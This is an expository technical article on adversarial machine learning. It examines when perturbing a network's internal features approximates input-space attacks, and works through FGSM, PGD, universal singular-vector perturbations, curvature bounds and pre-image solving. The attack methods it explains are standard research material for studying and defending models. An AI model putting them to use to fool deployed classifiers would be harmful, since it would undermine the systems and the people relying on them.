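# Feature-space perturbations as linear stand-ins for input-space adversarial attacks, and where the approximation fails

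## Background: perturbing the input and perturbing the features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and those against neural networks to 2013.

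Researchers who analyse these attacks or build defences against them often perturb the network's internal activations instead of its input. They treat this perturbation as a stand-in for what an attacker could do by changing the input. The justification is that a well-behaved function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so a small change to the input produces a predictable change in the activations. How well this argument holds depends on the size of the change and on which internal change the researcher picks.

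### Inputs, budgets and features

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then shifted the pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The result looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

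If an image is a list of numbers x and the change to it is another list δ, called the input perturbation, the network receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, which makes it precise to say that an image has changed "slightly". The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 entries, so shifting every entry by 0.007 gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.007 and ℓ2 size about 2.7. All perturbations up to a chosen size ε form a ball around the image, and ε is the attacker's budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formalize the attacker's power as this set of allowed perturbations, and choose the set to capture which images look alike.

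Small input perturbations can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) looked for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which almost every attack succeeds, and settled on 8/255 of the pixel range for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 2/255 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Attacks at those budgets cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 96.2% to 2.6%, and that of the ImageNet classifier ResNet-101 from 77.0% to 7.2%.

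A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. We can split the network into two parts. The lower part, the feature map g, turns the input x into a vector of internal activations z = g(x), called the features. The upper part, the head h, turns the features into an output, so the whole network is f(x) = h(g(x)). If we split GoogLeNet just before its last layer, g turns the panda image's 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 features, and h turns those into a score for each class.

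The cut creates a second place to attack. An input perturbation δ changes the pixels, and both parts of the network run on the result, giving h(g(x + δ)). For a feature perturbation η, g computes the features of the unchanged image and the researcher adds η to them before h runs, giving h(g(x) + η). The feature perturbation has a separate budget, ρ. An input perturbation also changes the features, by Δz = g(x + δ) − g(x), the induced feature change. How well η can stand in for δ depends on how closely it matches some Δz. The researcher chooses where to cut. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, cut an image classifier near its top, just before the final pooling of activations, and a 24-layer text classifier near its bottom, at layer 3.

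In computer security, features are often defined by hand-written rules instead of learned. A malware detector, for example, may represent an app as a vector with an entry for each permission the app requests or each system function it calls. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks on such detectors. These rules can't be differentiated or inverted, so an attacker who has worked out an evasive feature vector must still search for a working program that has those features. The code that adds one feature also tends to add others, which the paper calls side-effect features. A learned feature map usually can't be inverted either, but it is differentiable, so the gradient passes from the features back to the pixels. The calculus behind feature perturbations requires differentiability, so it applies only to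 learned features.

### Attacking and training with the gradient

Training a network lowers its loss L, which is small when the network confidently gives the right label. An attacker keeps the network fixed and raises the loss by changing the input x. The attacker can choose this change using the gradient ∇ₓL, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

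δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the loss gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball. For a deep network, FGSM is a guess that treats the loss as linear across the whole ball, but it often works. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images made from MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1.

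Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this success to the number of input dimensions. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Changing each input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. In the panda example, ε is 0.007 and there are 150,528 inputs. If the weights averaged 0.01 in magnitude, the sum would shift by about 10.5, although no single pixel would visibly change.

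Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps of length α, recomputing the gradient at each new point and projecting the image back into the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. It therefore relies on the loss being roughly linear over α rather than over the whole of ε. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients will rarely do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

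Adversarial training defends a network by training it on attacked inputs. Each training step searches for the δ within budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss at x + δ. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% this way, though they tested with the same one-step attack they used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack they tried. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, though it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires more computation. They still consider it an open problem to build a model that resists such attacks and stays accurate.

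### The Jacobian and its singular values

FGSM linearises the loss, which is a scalar. To approximate how an input perturbation changes the features, we linearise the feature map, which outputs a vector, using its Jacobian.

Start with one input and one output. If z = x², the derivative at x = 3 is 6, so raising x by 0.01 should raise z by about 0.06. The true rise is 0.0601. With several inputs there is one such derivative for each, computed while the others stay fixed: the partial derivatives. With several outputs there is one row of partial derivatives for each output. The Jacobian J is the table that stacks these rows. Parr and Howard (2018), in *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning*, use the pair of functions

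z₁ = 3x₁²x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂⁸

whose Jacobian has the rows (6x₁x₂, 3x₁²) and (2, 8x₂⁷). At the point x = (1, 1) these are (6, 3) and (2, 8). Multiplying J by an input change δ gives the linear estimate Jδ of the induced feature change: each output's estimate is the sum of its partial derivatives, each times the change in the matching input. Two changes of different size show what the estimate is worth here.

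| Input change δ | Linear estimate Jδ | Induced change Δz |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | (0.09, 0.10) | (0.091, 0.103) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 1.0) | (0.993, 1.344) |

The gap between the last two columns is the linearisation error. In z₂ it grows from about 0.003 to 0.34, more than a hundredfold, when the input change is ten times as large. This happens because the eighth power curves sharply, while the Jacobian gives only the slope at the starting point.

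J also stretches some directions more than others. The input changes of length 1 form a circle, which J maps to an ellipse. The lengths of the ellipse's half-axes are the singular values of J, here about 9.7 and 4.3. A short step along (0.53, 0.85) becomes about 9.7 times as long in feature space, and an equal step along (0.85, −0.53) about 4.3 times as long. The largest singular value is the norm ‖J‖, the most that J can stretch any input change. If a singular value is zero, a step along the corresponding input direction does not change the features to first order.

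For the GoogLeNet cut above, J would have 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, some 154 million entries. Attackers seldom need to write it out. By the chain rule, as Roth and colleagues note, the gradient at the input is the gradient at the features multiplied by the transposed Jacobian, that is, J with its rows and columns swapped:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ∇_zL

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works out this product layer by layer without ever storing J.

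### Reasons for perturbing features

One reason to attack the features is that it takes less computation than attacking the input. Finding η requires only the ∇_zL factor of the chain rule, so the backward pass can stop at the cut, and a single forward pass through g can serve every PGD step. The saving shrinks as the cut moves closer to the input. In language models, even feature attacks take a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that eight PGD steps on the hidden states take about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, the variant of adversarial training that perturbs features.

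The obstacle is more basic for text, because a language model's input consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient can point in a promising direction, but there may be no token there, so an attacker has to search through substitutions. But the model first converts each token into a vector of real numbers, and PGD works on these vectors as it does on pixels.

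Some researchers also expect features to be a better place than inputs to look for failures. A limit on pixel changes allows faint noise but excludes a view of the same panda from another angle, even though people would recognise only the second change. Casper and colleagues describe the upper layers as more compressed, abstract and structured than the input, and hypothesise that a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger by perturbing those layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give a similar reason for perturbing the activations of language models. No theorem supports this hypothesis about what networks learn.

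Early evidence was mixed on whether to perturb the input or the hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a previous study got its best results by perturbing hidden layers. In their own experiments, networks whose activations had no upper limit learned to make them very large, which made a perturbation η of fixed size insignificant. They concluded that for such networks it was usually better to perturb the input. Pixels don't have this problem because their range is fixed. Features also lack a common scale, since one unit may vary far more than another. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that corrects for this, but it made no clear difference to their results.

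### Accuracy and reachability

When the head is a single linear layer, the best feature attack can be found without a search. Each class has a weight vector, and Roth and colleagues prove that the most efficient way to turn one class into another is to move the features along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. But an attacker can change only the pixels, and Roth and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say whether any change to the pixels would move the features this way.

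Whether η can stand in for δ depends on accuracy and reachability. The linear estimate Jδ is accurate if it is close to the induced change Δz at the budget in use. The chosen η is reachable if some δ within that budget moves the features by η.

Whether the linear estimate is accurate is a separate question from whether an input perturbation can produce a given feature perturbation η. If g maps a number x to the pair (x, 2x), the linear estimate is exact for every input perturbation δ because g is linear. But the features always change by (δ, 2δ), so no input perturbation of any size produces η = (1, 0). If instead g(x) = x³ and the input is x = 0, the derivative is zero, so the linear estimate predicts no feature change for any δ. But δ = 1 changes the feature by 1, and any η can be produced with a large enough budget.

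An unreachable η is useless to an attacker, who has to deliver an actual image or prompt, but it may be useful to a defender. Casper and colleagues, who train against feature perturbations, observe that real inputs cannot produce every internal state. They consider this an advantage of the method, because a defender who does not know which inputs will cause failures may want to train on more internal states than the known inputs can produce.

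## The first-order argument from input to features

The linear estimate comes from Taylor's theorem. Close to a point x, a smooth function equals its value at x, plus its slope times the step away from x, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than the step. For the feature map this means

g(x + δ) = g(x) + Jδ + r(δ)

where J is the Jacobian at x and r(δ) is the remainder. Subtracting g(x) from both sides gives Δz = Jδ + r(δ), so the remainder is the linearisation error.

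Many researchers drop the remainder. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) does so for the hidden layers of image classifiers, on the grounds that adversarial perturbations are typically very small. More recently, *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies on a first-order approximation of the feature extractor to defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. Whether δ is small enough to justify dropping the remainder also depends on the feature map.

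### The size of the remainder

An exact formula for Δz shows what the linear estimate leaves out. Suppose we move from x to x + δ in a straight line, with t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At the point x + tδ, the features change at the rate J(x + tδ)δ. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives

Δz = (∫₀¹ J(x + tδ) dt) δ

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, state this as a theorem and call the integral the average Jacobian on the line segment. The formula is exact, and the linear estimate approximates it by replacing the average Jacobian with the Jacobian at the starting point.

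In the earlier example, z = x², the slope rises from 6 to 6.02 as x goes from 3 to 3.01. Multiplying the average slope, 6.01, by the step of 0.01 gives the true change of 0.0601, while using the initial slope gives 0.06.

Subtracting Jδ from the exact formula leaves the error:

r(δ) = ∫₀¹ (J(x + tδ) − J(x)) δ dt

The error therefore depends on how much J changes along the line. A feature map that stretches its inputs a thousandfold has no linearisation error if it stretches them the same way everywhere.

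To bound the error, we need a limit on how fast J changes. J is β-Lipschitz if the Jacobians at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. At x + tδ, which is a distance t‖δ‖ from x, J has then changed by at most βt‖δ‖. Putting this into the integral gives

‖r(δ)‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ βt‖δ‖² dt = (β/2)‖δ‖²

For z = x², the slope 2x changes by 2 for each unit of x, so β = 2. The bound for a step of 0.01 is 0.0001, which equals the gap between 0.0601 and 0.06.

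Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call β the curvature constant. For a function with second derivatives, β is the largest norm of its second derivative. The bound also covers some functions that lack a second derivative at certain points, such as the ELU activation with its parameter set to 1, whose slope is continuous at zero but changes at a different rate on each side.

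The derivation compares J only with its value at x, so we can use the smallest β that works for this x. Entesari and colleagues call such a constant "anchored". In their experiments on networks trained to read handwritten digits, anchored constants gave significantly smaller bounds than constants that must hold for every pair of points.

Because the bound is quadratic, halving the perturbation divides it by four. Relative to the linear estimate, the bound halves. If J stretches δ by a factor s, the estimate has length s‖δ‖, and the relative error is at most

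β‖δ‖ / (2s)

This ratio depends on the direction of δ. For the same β and budget, it is twenty times larger along a direction that J multiplies by 0.1 than along one that J multiplies by 2. If J maps δ to zero, the linear estimate is zero and the remainder is the whole feature change. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, note that an analysis might then need higher-order terms.

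The remainder bound can also turn a linear estimate into a guarantee. Suppose a classifier scores the right class 1 point above the next-highest class, and the gradient of that gap has norm 1. The linear estimate puts the nearest possible misclassification at a distance of 1. If the gap has a curvature constant of 1, a perturbation of size ε could reduce it by as much as ε + ε²/2, so the classification is guaranteed not to change only for ε below about 0.73.

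Entesari and colleagues derive a formula for this radius and use it to certify image classifiers. They trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network to have low curvature. It classified 56.19% of test images correctly, and for 47.16% of the images they could prove that no perturbation of ℓ2 size up to 36/255 would change the correct prediction. Under PGD attacks of the same size, the network still classified 48.46% correctly, so the certified figure was at most 1.3 percentage points below the true robust accuracy. But a six-layer network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of zero at that size, because ordinary training does not keep β small enough for the quadratic bound to be informative.

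### ReLU networks and the kink

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the weight matrices of successive layers, the Jacobian after k layers is

J = D_kW_k ⋯ D₂W₂D₁W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Balda and colleagues derive the same product for smooth activations, where the D matrices contain the slopes of the activations.

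While the activation pattern stays fixed, so do the D matrices and J. The average Jacobian then equals the starting one, so the linearisation error is exactly zero, however long the step. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, is likewise linear until a different value becomes the largest.

A feature map with two inputs and two features shows what happens when the pattern changes:

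g(x) = (ReLU(2x₁), ReLU(0.1x₂ + 1))

At x = (0.2, 0) the features are (0.4, 1). Both units are on, so J is the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 0.1.

For δ = (−0.1, 0), the linear estimate of the change in the first feature is 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2. The feature falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the estimate is exact. For δ = (−0.5, 0), the estimate is −1. But the feature starts at 0.4 and a ReLU output cannot go below zero, so the true change is −0.4.

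The formula with the average Jacobian still gives the right answer. The first unit switches off when x₁ reaches 0, which is 40% of the way along the path. Its slope is 2 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average slope is 0.8, which gives a change of 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this idea to find every switching point on a line between two inputs. If a ReLU's input changes linearly from a to b and changes sign, it reaches zero at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way. Here a = 0.4 and b = −0.6, which gives 0.4. The algorithm finds the switching points of the first layer, then those of the second layer within each resulting piece, and continues this way through the network. For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a line from an all-black image to a test image crossed on average about 2,600, 3,600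 and 14,100 linear pieces. Adversarial perturbations are much shorter than these lines, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they also cross many pieces and that the gradient changes considerably along them.

The quadratic bound does not apply across a kink. In the two-feature example, the first entry of J is 2 at x₁ = 0.001 and 0 at x₁ = −0.001. These points are 0.002 apart, so β would have to be at least 1,000. Points closer to the kink would require a larger β, so no finite β works.

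Past the kink, the error is the jump in slope times the distance travelled beyond it. For δ = (−0.5, 0), this is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The error grows in proportion to that distance, not with the square of ‖δ‖, so a smaller budget may not help when the input starts near a kink. From x₁ = 0.001, a step of −0.1 has a linear estimate of −0.2 but a true effect of −0.002. Halving the step halves the estimate and leaves the true effect unchanged.

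The ReLU has no slope at its kink. Sokolić and colleagues set the slope there to 0 and point out that such inputs have zero measure, so an input drawn at random almost never lands on one. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe a more careful alternative, the Clarke sub-differential, which for the ReLU replaces the missing slope at zero with the whole range from 0 to 1. Both conventions supply a Jacobian at the starting point, but they don't limit the error for a path that crosses a kink, and such paths are common.

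Some recent work applies the smooth bound to ReLU networks anyway. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, assume that the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz throughout the perturbation ball. They justify this by noting that activations such as ReLU, GELU and sigmoid are Lipschitz. But the quadratic error term requires the activation's derivative to be Lipschitz, not just the activation itself. GELU and sigmoid meet this requirement but ReLU does not, so the quadratic term is unjustified for any ReLU network with a kink inside the ball.

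Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation makes the bound valid, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. The softplus function log(1 + e^(cu))/c approaches ReLU(u) as the sharpness c increases, and at c = 100 the two never differ by more than 0.007. With this softplus in the two-feature example, β becomes 100 and the quadratic bound for δ = (−0.5, 0) is 12.5, while the actual error is still about 0.6.

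Reducing the softplus's sharpness, c, lowers the bound but also changes the network. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) learns c during training and penalises large values. It also shifts the softplus to pass through the origin, because otherwise the output grows without limit as c approaches zero. With the shift, the activation ranges from a straight line at low sharpness to a ReLU at high sharpness.

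### From an input ball to a feature ellipsoid

The singular value decomposition of J describes what the linear estimate predicts for all perturbations within the budget, not just one. It consists of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, matching perpendicular feature directions u₁, u₂, …, and singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. J maps a unit step along vᵢ to a step of length σᵢ along uᵢ.

Write δ as a combination of the input directions, with coefficients cᵢ. An ℓ2 budget of ε means that the squares of the coefficients add up to at most ε². The feature change Jδ then has coefficients yᵢ = σᵢcᵢ, so

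(y₁/σ₁)² + (y₂/σ₂)² + … ≤ ε²

This describes an ellipsoid with half-axes εσ₁, εσ₂ and so on. In the two-feature example, the disc of radius 0.1 around x becomes an ellipse that extends 0.2 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. An ℓ∞ budget allows a cube of perturbations instead of a ball, and J maps the cube to a shape with flat sides, which in this example is a rectangle with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.01.

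The ellipsoid has zero width in any direction where the singular value is zero, which always happens when there are more features than inputs. The first pooling layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 features, so the ellipsoid has at most 150,528 dimensions in an 802,816-dimensional space. The last layer of GoogLeNet has fewer features than inputs. J has at most 1,024 non-zero singular values there, so at least 149,504 independent directions in pixel space have no first-order effect on the features.

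The ellipsoid only approximates the set of feature changes that inputs can cause. For a smooth feature map, every induced change Δz is within (β/2)ε² of a point of the ellipsoid, and every point of the ellipsoid is within the same distance of some induced change. A kink can make the error much larger. In the two-feature example with a budget of 0.5, the ellipse extends from −1 to 1 along the first feature, but the true set is only the part to the right of −0.4. The feature perturbation η = (−0.8, 0) is well inside the ellipse, but no input produces it. Even for a smooth map, finding the δ that produces a chosen η requires inverting J.

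The longest axis of the ellipsoid is the direction in which the features can move farthest, and Khrulkov and Oseledets used it to build an attack. They find it with the power method, which starts from an arbitrary δ, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to the allowed size, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. They modify the method for an ℓ∞ budget and apply it to 64 images at once to find a single perturbation that moves the features of all of them. Storing the Jacobians of 64 images at VGG-19's first pooling layer would take about 30 terabytes, so they compute only the products with J and Jᵀ.

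With perturbations limited to 10 units on the 0–255 pixel scale, the best one for each of three classifiers changed the predicted label of 44% to 60% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. But a larger singular value did not reliably mean a stronger attack. In VGG-16, a perturbation built from a layer with a singular value of 6,283 changed 50% of the labels, while one from a layer with a value of 1,166 changed 52%. The singular value measures only how far the features move, and the effect of this movement on the label also depends on the head h.

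### Error growth with depth

A deep feature map is a chain of layers, and its β is usually unknown. We can instead bound the error one layer at a time. Let z₀ = x be the input and z_k the output of layer k. J_k is the Jacobian of layer k alone, taken at the unperturbed features, and β_k is its curvature constant. The perturbation starts as Δz₀ = δ. Applying Taylor's theorem to layer k gives

Δz_k = J_kΔz_{k−1} + r_k, with ‖r_k‖ ≤ (β_k/2)‖Δz_{k−1}‖²

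By the chain rule, the linear estimate after layer k is J_k times the estimate after layer k − 1. Subtracting this estimate from Δz_k shows that the error after layer k has two parts: J_k times the error after layer k − 1, and the new remainder r_k. If e_k is the length of the error after layer k, then

e_k ≤ ‖J_k‖e_{k−1} + (β_k/2)‖Δz_{k−1}‖²

with e₀ = 0. The first term carries the old error forward, and the second adds the error from the new layer's own curvature.

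To use this inequality for every perturbation in the budget, we also need a limit on ‖Δz_{k−1}‖. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. Suppose each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, a Jacobian norm of 2 and β = 1, and the input perturbation has length 0.1. Each layer can then at most double the feature change.

| Layer | Old error carried forward | New error from curvature | Bound on total error | Largest possible change | Error bound as share of largest change |
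|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 37.5% |

The share in the last column triples from the first layer to the second and more than doubles at each layer after that. At the sixth layer, the error bound exceeds the largest possible change. More than half of the bound after four layers comes from the fourth layer's own curvature, because the curvature term depends on the square of the perturbation, which can be as large as 0.8 when it enters that layer. A budget of 0.01 would make every percentage in the table ten times smaller.

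Entesari and colleagues get the same numbers by instead bounding the curvature constant of the whole chain, again layer by layer. With the values above, their rule gives constants of 1, 6, 28 and 120 after one to four layers. Multiplying each by ‖δ‖²/2 = 0.005 gives 0.005, 0.03, 0.14 and 0.60.

These layer values are plausible for a smooth network. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation, Entesari and colleagues bound β by the product of the activation's largest second derivative, the norm of W, and the length of W's longest row. The largest second derivative of tanh is about 0.77, so if W has norm 2 and no row longer than 0.6, β is at most about 0.92.

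For ReLU layers, the curvature term has to change. The new error is zero if no unit switches on or off, but otherwise it can be as large as ‖W_k‖‖Δz_{k−1}‖, which is also the upper bound on the feature change itself.

These are all worst-case bounds. The error reaches them only if the perturbation lies along the direction that each layer stretches most, the curvature is at its maximum throughout, and the errors from different layers point the same way. Real layers may not align like this. For example, if one layer multiplies two features by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2, each layer has norm 2. The product of the norms allows a fourfold stretch, but together the layers leave every perturbation unchanged.

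*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives another reason why the product of layer norms can be far too large. The product bound holds for every activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including ones whose slope can be −1. It does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh always lie between 0 and 1.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) instead bounds the constant from above using the product of layer norms and from below using the Jacobians at data points.

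We need the bounds when a guarantee has to cover every perturbation in the budget. For a single known perturbation δ, we can instead run the network on x and x + δ, compute Jδ by automatic differentiation, and measure the difference between the actual change in features and Jδ.

### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

Many modern networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes x + φ(x). The Jacobian of the block is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the branch φ. The Lipschitz constant of the block is therefore at most 1 plus that of the branch, a bound given by Luo and colleagues. The skip connection is linear, so the block has the same β as the branch.

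Residual connections can therefore raise or lower the error bound, depending on the branch. If every layer in the four-layer example becomes a residual branch, the block constant rises from 2 to 3. The error bound after four blocks is then 5.4, which is 67% of the largest possible change of 8.1. But if each branch has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 and still has β = 1, the block constant is 1.2, and the error bound is about 0.046, which is 22% of the largest possible change of 0.207. A deep residual network can stay close to linear if each block changes its input only slightly.

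Batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation across the data. After training, the standard deviations are fixed, so the operation is linear and adds no curvature, but it can still enlarge an existing error. Srinivas and colleagues point out that its norm is one divided by the smallest standard deviation, so a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 has its perturbation multiplied by ten. When they forced this norm to equal one, their models tended to diverge or failed to train. They instead gave each normalisation layer an upper limit on its norm, and let training adjust and penalise that limit.

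Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, divides by the standard deviation of the current input's features. A perturbation therefore changes the divisor as well as the features, which makes the operation nonlinear. Its curvature is greatest where the standard deviation is small.

Self-attention is harder to bound. It computes each token's new vector as a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, with weights that also depend on the tokens. Luo and colleagues explain that self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant near any given input, but no single constant for all inputs. One local bound they quote grows with the square of the input's norm and roughly with the square of the number of tokens. A tighter one grows only with the square root of the number of tokens.

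A tiny attention layer shows why the input's size matters. Let there be two tokens, each a single number, and let every weight matrix equal 1. The output for the first token is px₁ + (1 − p)x₂, where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x₁(x₁ − x₂)))

At x₁ = 0 the two tokens have equal weight, and the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. This slope is 0.75 when x₂ = 1, 25.5 when x₂ = 10, and 2,500.5 when x₂ = 100. It grows without limit as x₂ increases, so no fixed constant bounds it for all values of x₂.

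The linear estimate can also fail here without any kink. If x₂ = 10 and x₁ = 0, the output is 5. When x₁ rises to 0.1, the linear estimate of the change in output is 2.55, and the true change is 2.32. When x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, the estimate is 12.75, but the true change is 4.92. Nearly all the weight has moved to the second token by then, and the output cannot exceed 10 because it is an average of the two tokens.

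Many transformers normalise the features before each attention layer. This limits the size of the vectors that attention receives, so for any fixed number of tokens the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant and a finite β.

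## Finding an input change for a chosen feature change

The linear estimate starts from an input change and predicts a feature change. A researcher who has chosen a feature perturbation η has to work in the opposite direction and find an input perturbation δ for which

g(x + δ) ≈ z + η

Roth and colleagues call this a pre-image problem because x + δ is a pre-image of the features z + η. If the linear estimate were exact, we would only have to solve Jδ = η. Roboticists face the same problem, which they call inverse kinematics, when they choose joint angles to bring a robot's hand to a target position. The joint angles correspond to the pixels, and the hand's position to the features. *Introduction to Inverse Kinematics* (Buss, 2009) explains how to solve the problem with the Jacobian.

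### Range, null space and the pseudo-inverse

The range of J is the set of feature changes Jδ that some input change δ produces. If η is outside the range, Jδ = η has no solution. The null space of J is the set of input changes that J maps to zero. Adding one of these to a solution gives another solution.

At GoogLeNet's last layer, every η is in the range of J if none of J's 1,024 singular values is zero, and each η has many solutions because the null space has almost as many dimensions as the input. VGG-19's first pooling layer has more features than the input has pixel values, so almost every η is outside the range. If we pick η's direction uniformly at random there, on average at most 18.75% of its squared length is in the range.

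The pseudo-inverse J† gives an answer in both cases. If η is in the range, δ = J†η is the smallest solution. If not, J†η brings Jδ as close to η as possible, and is the smallest δ that does so. In terms of the singular value decomposition,

J†η = Σ (uᵢ·η / σᵢ) vᵢ

where the sum runs over the non-zero singular values. A feature change of length 1 along uᵢ therefore costs an input change of length 1/σᵢ.

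In the earlier two-feature example, the singular values are 2 and 0.1. Producing η = (0.2, 0) requires an input change of length 0.1, while η = (0, 0.2) requires one of length 2. The two feature perturbations have the same size, but only the first is reachable with an input budget of 0.1. For the map from x to (x, 2x), η = (1, 0) is outside the range. The pseudo-inverse gives δ = 0.2, which changes the features by (0.2, 0.4) and misses the target by about 0.89.

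"Smallest" here means smallest in the ℓ2 norm. If the budget instead limits the largest change to any pixel (an ℓ∞ budget), another solution may fit it better. Suppose the only feature is 3x₁ + x₂ and we want to raise it by 1. The pseudo-inverse gives δ = (0.3, 0.1). Adding (−0.05, 0.15), which is in the null space, gives (0.25, 0.25). This solution has a larger ℓ2 norm but fits an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, which the pseudo-inverse solution exceeds.

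### Damping and repeated linearisation

The pseudo-inverse ignores directions whose singular value is exactly zero, but it multiplies the matching component of η by 1,000 when the singular value is 0.001. The resulting δ may be too large for the linear estimate to describe its effect on the features.

Damped least squares accepts a less exact match in return for a smaller δ. It minimises

‖Jδ − η‖² + λ²‖δ‖²

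where the damping constant λ sets how heavily to penalise the input change. The solution has the same form as the pseudo-inverse, with σᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ²) in place of 1/σᵢ. The two factors are almost equal when σᵢ is much larger than λ. As σᵢ approaches zero, the damped factor also approaches zero. It is never larger than 1/(2λ).

With λ = 0.1 in the two-feature example, η = (0.2, 0) still requires a δ of ℓ2 length about 0.1. For η = (0, 0.2), the length falls from 2 to 1, but the second feature rises by only 0.1, half the requested amount. We can also choose λ to fit an ℓ2 budget ε. When the pseudo-inverse solution exceeds the budget, the best δ within it, according to the linear estimate, is the damped solution of length exactly ε. For η = (0, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, this requires λ ≈ 0.44, and the second feature rises by only 0.01.

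All these formulas use the Jacobian at the starting point. To allow for curvature, we can take a step, compute the Jacobian at the new point, and solve again for the remaining change. For example, suppose the feature is z = x² and we want to move it from 9, at x = 3, to 16. The slope is 6, so the first step is 7/6, which overshoots to a feature value of 17.36. The slope there is 8.33, and the second step brings the feature to 16.03. After the third step it is within 0.00002 of the target.

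This works badly for a target that no input can reach. If we aim for −1 instead of 16, x goes from 3 to 1.33, 0.29, −1.57, −0.47 and 0.84, and never settles. With damping of λ = 2, each step halves x, so the feature approaches 0, which is as close to −1 as a square can get.

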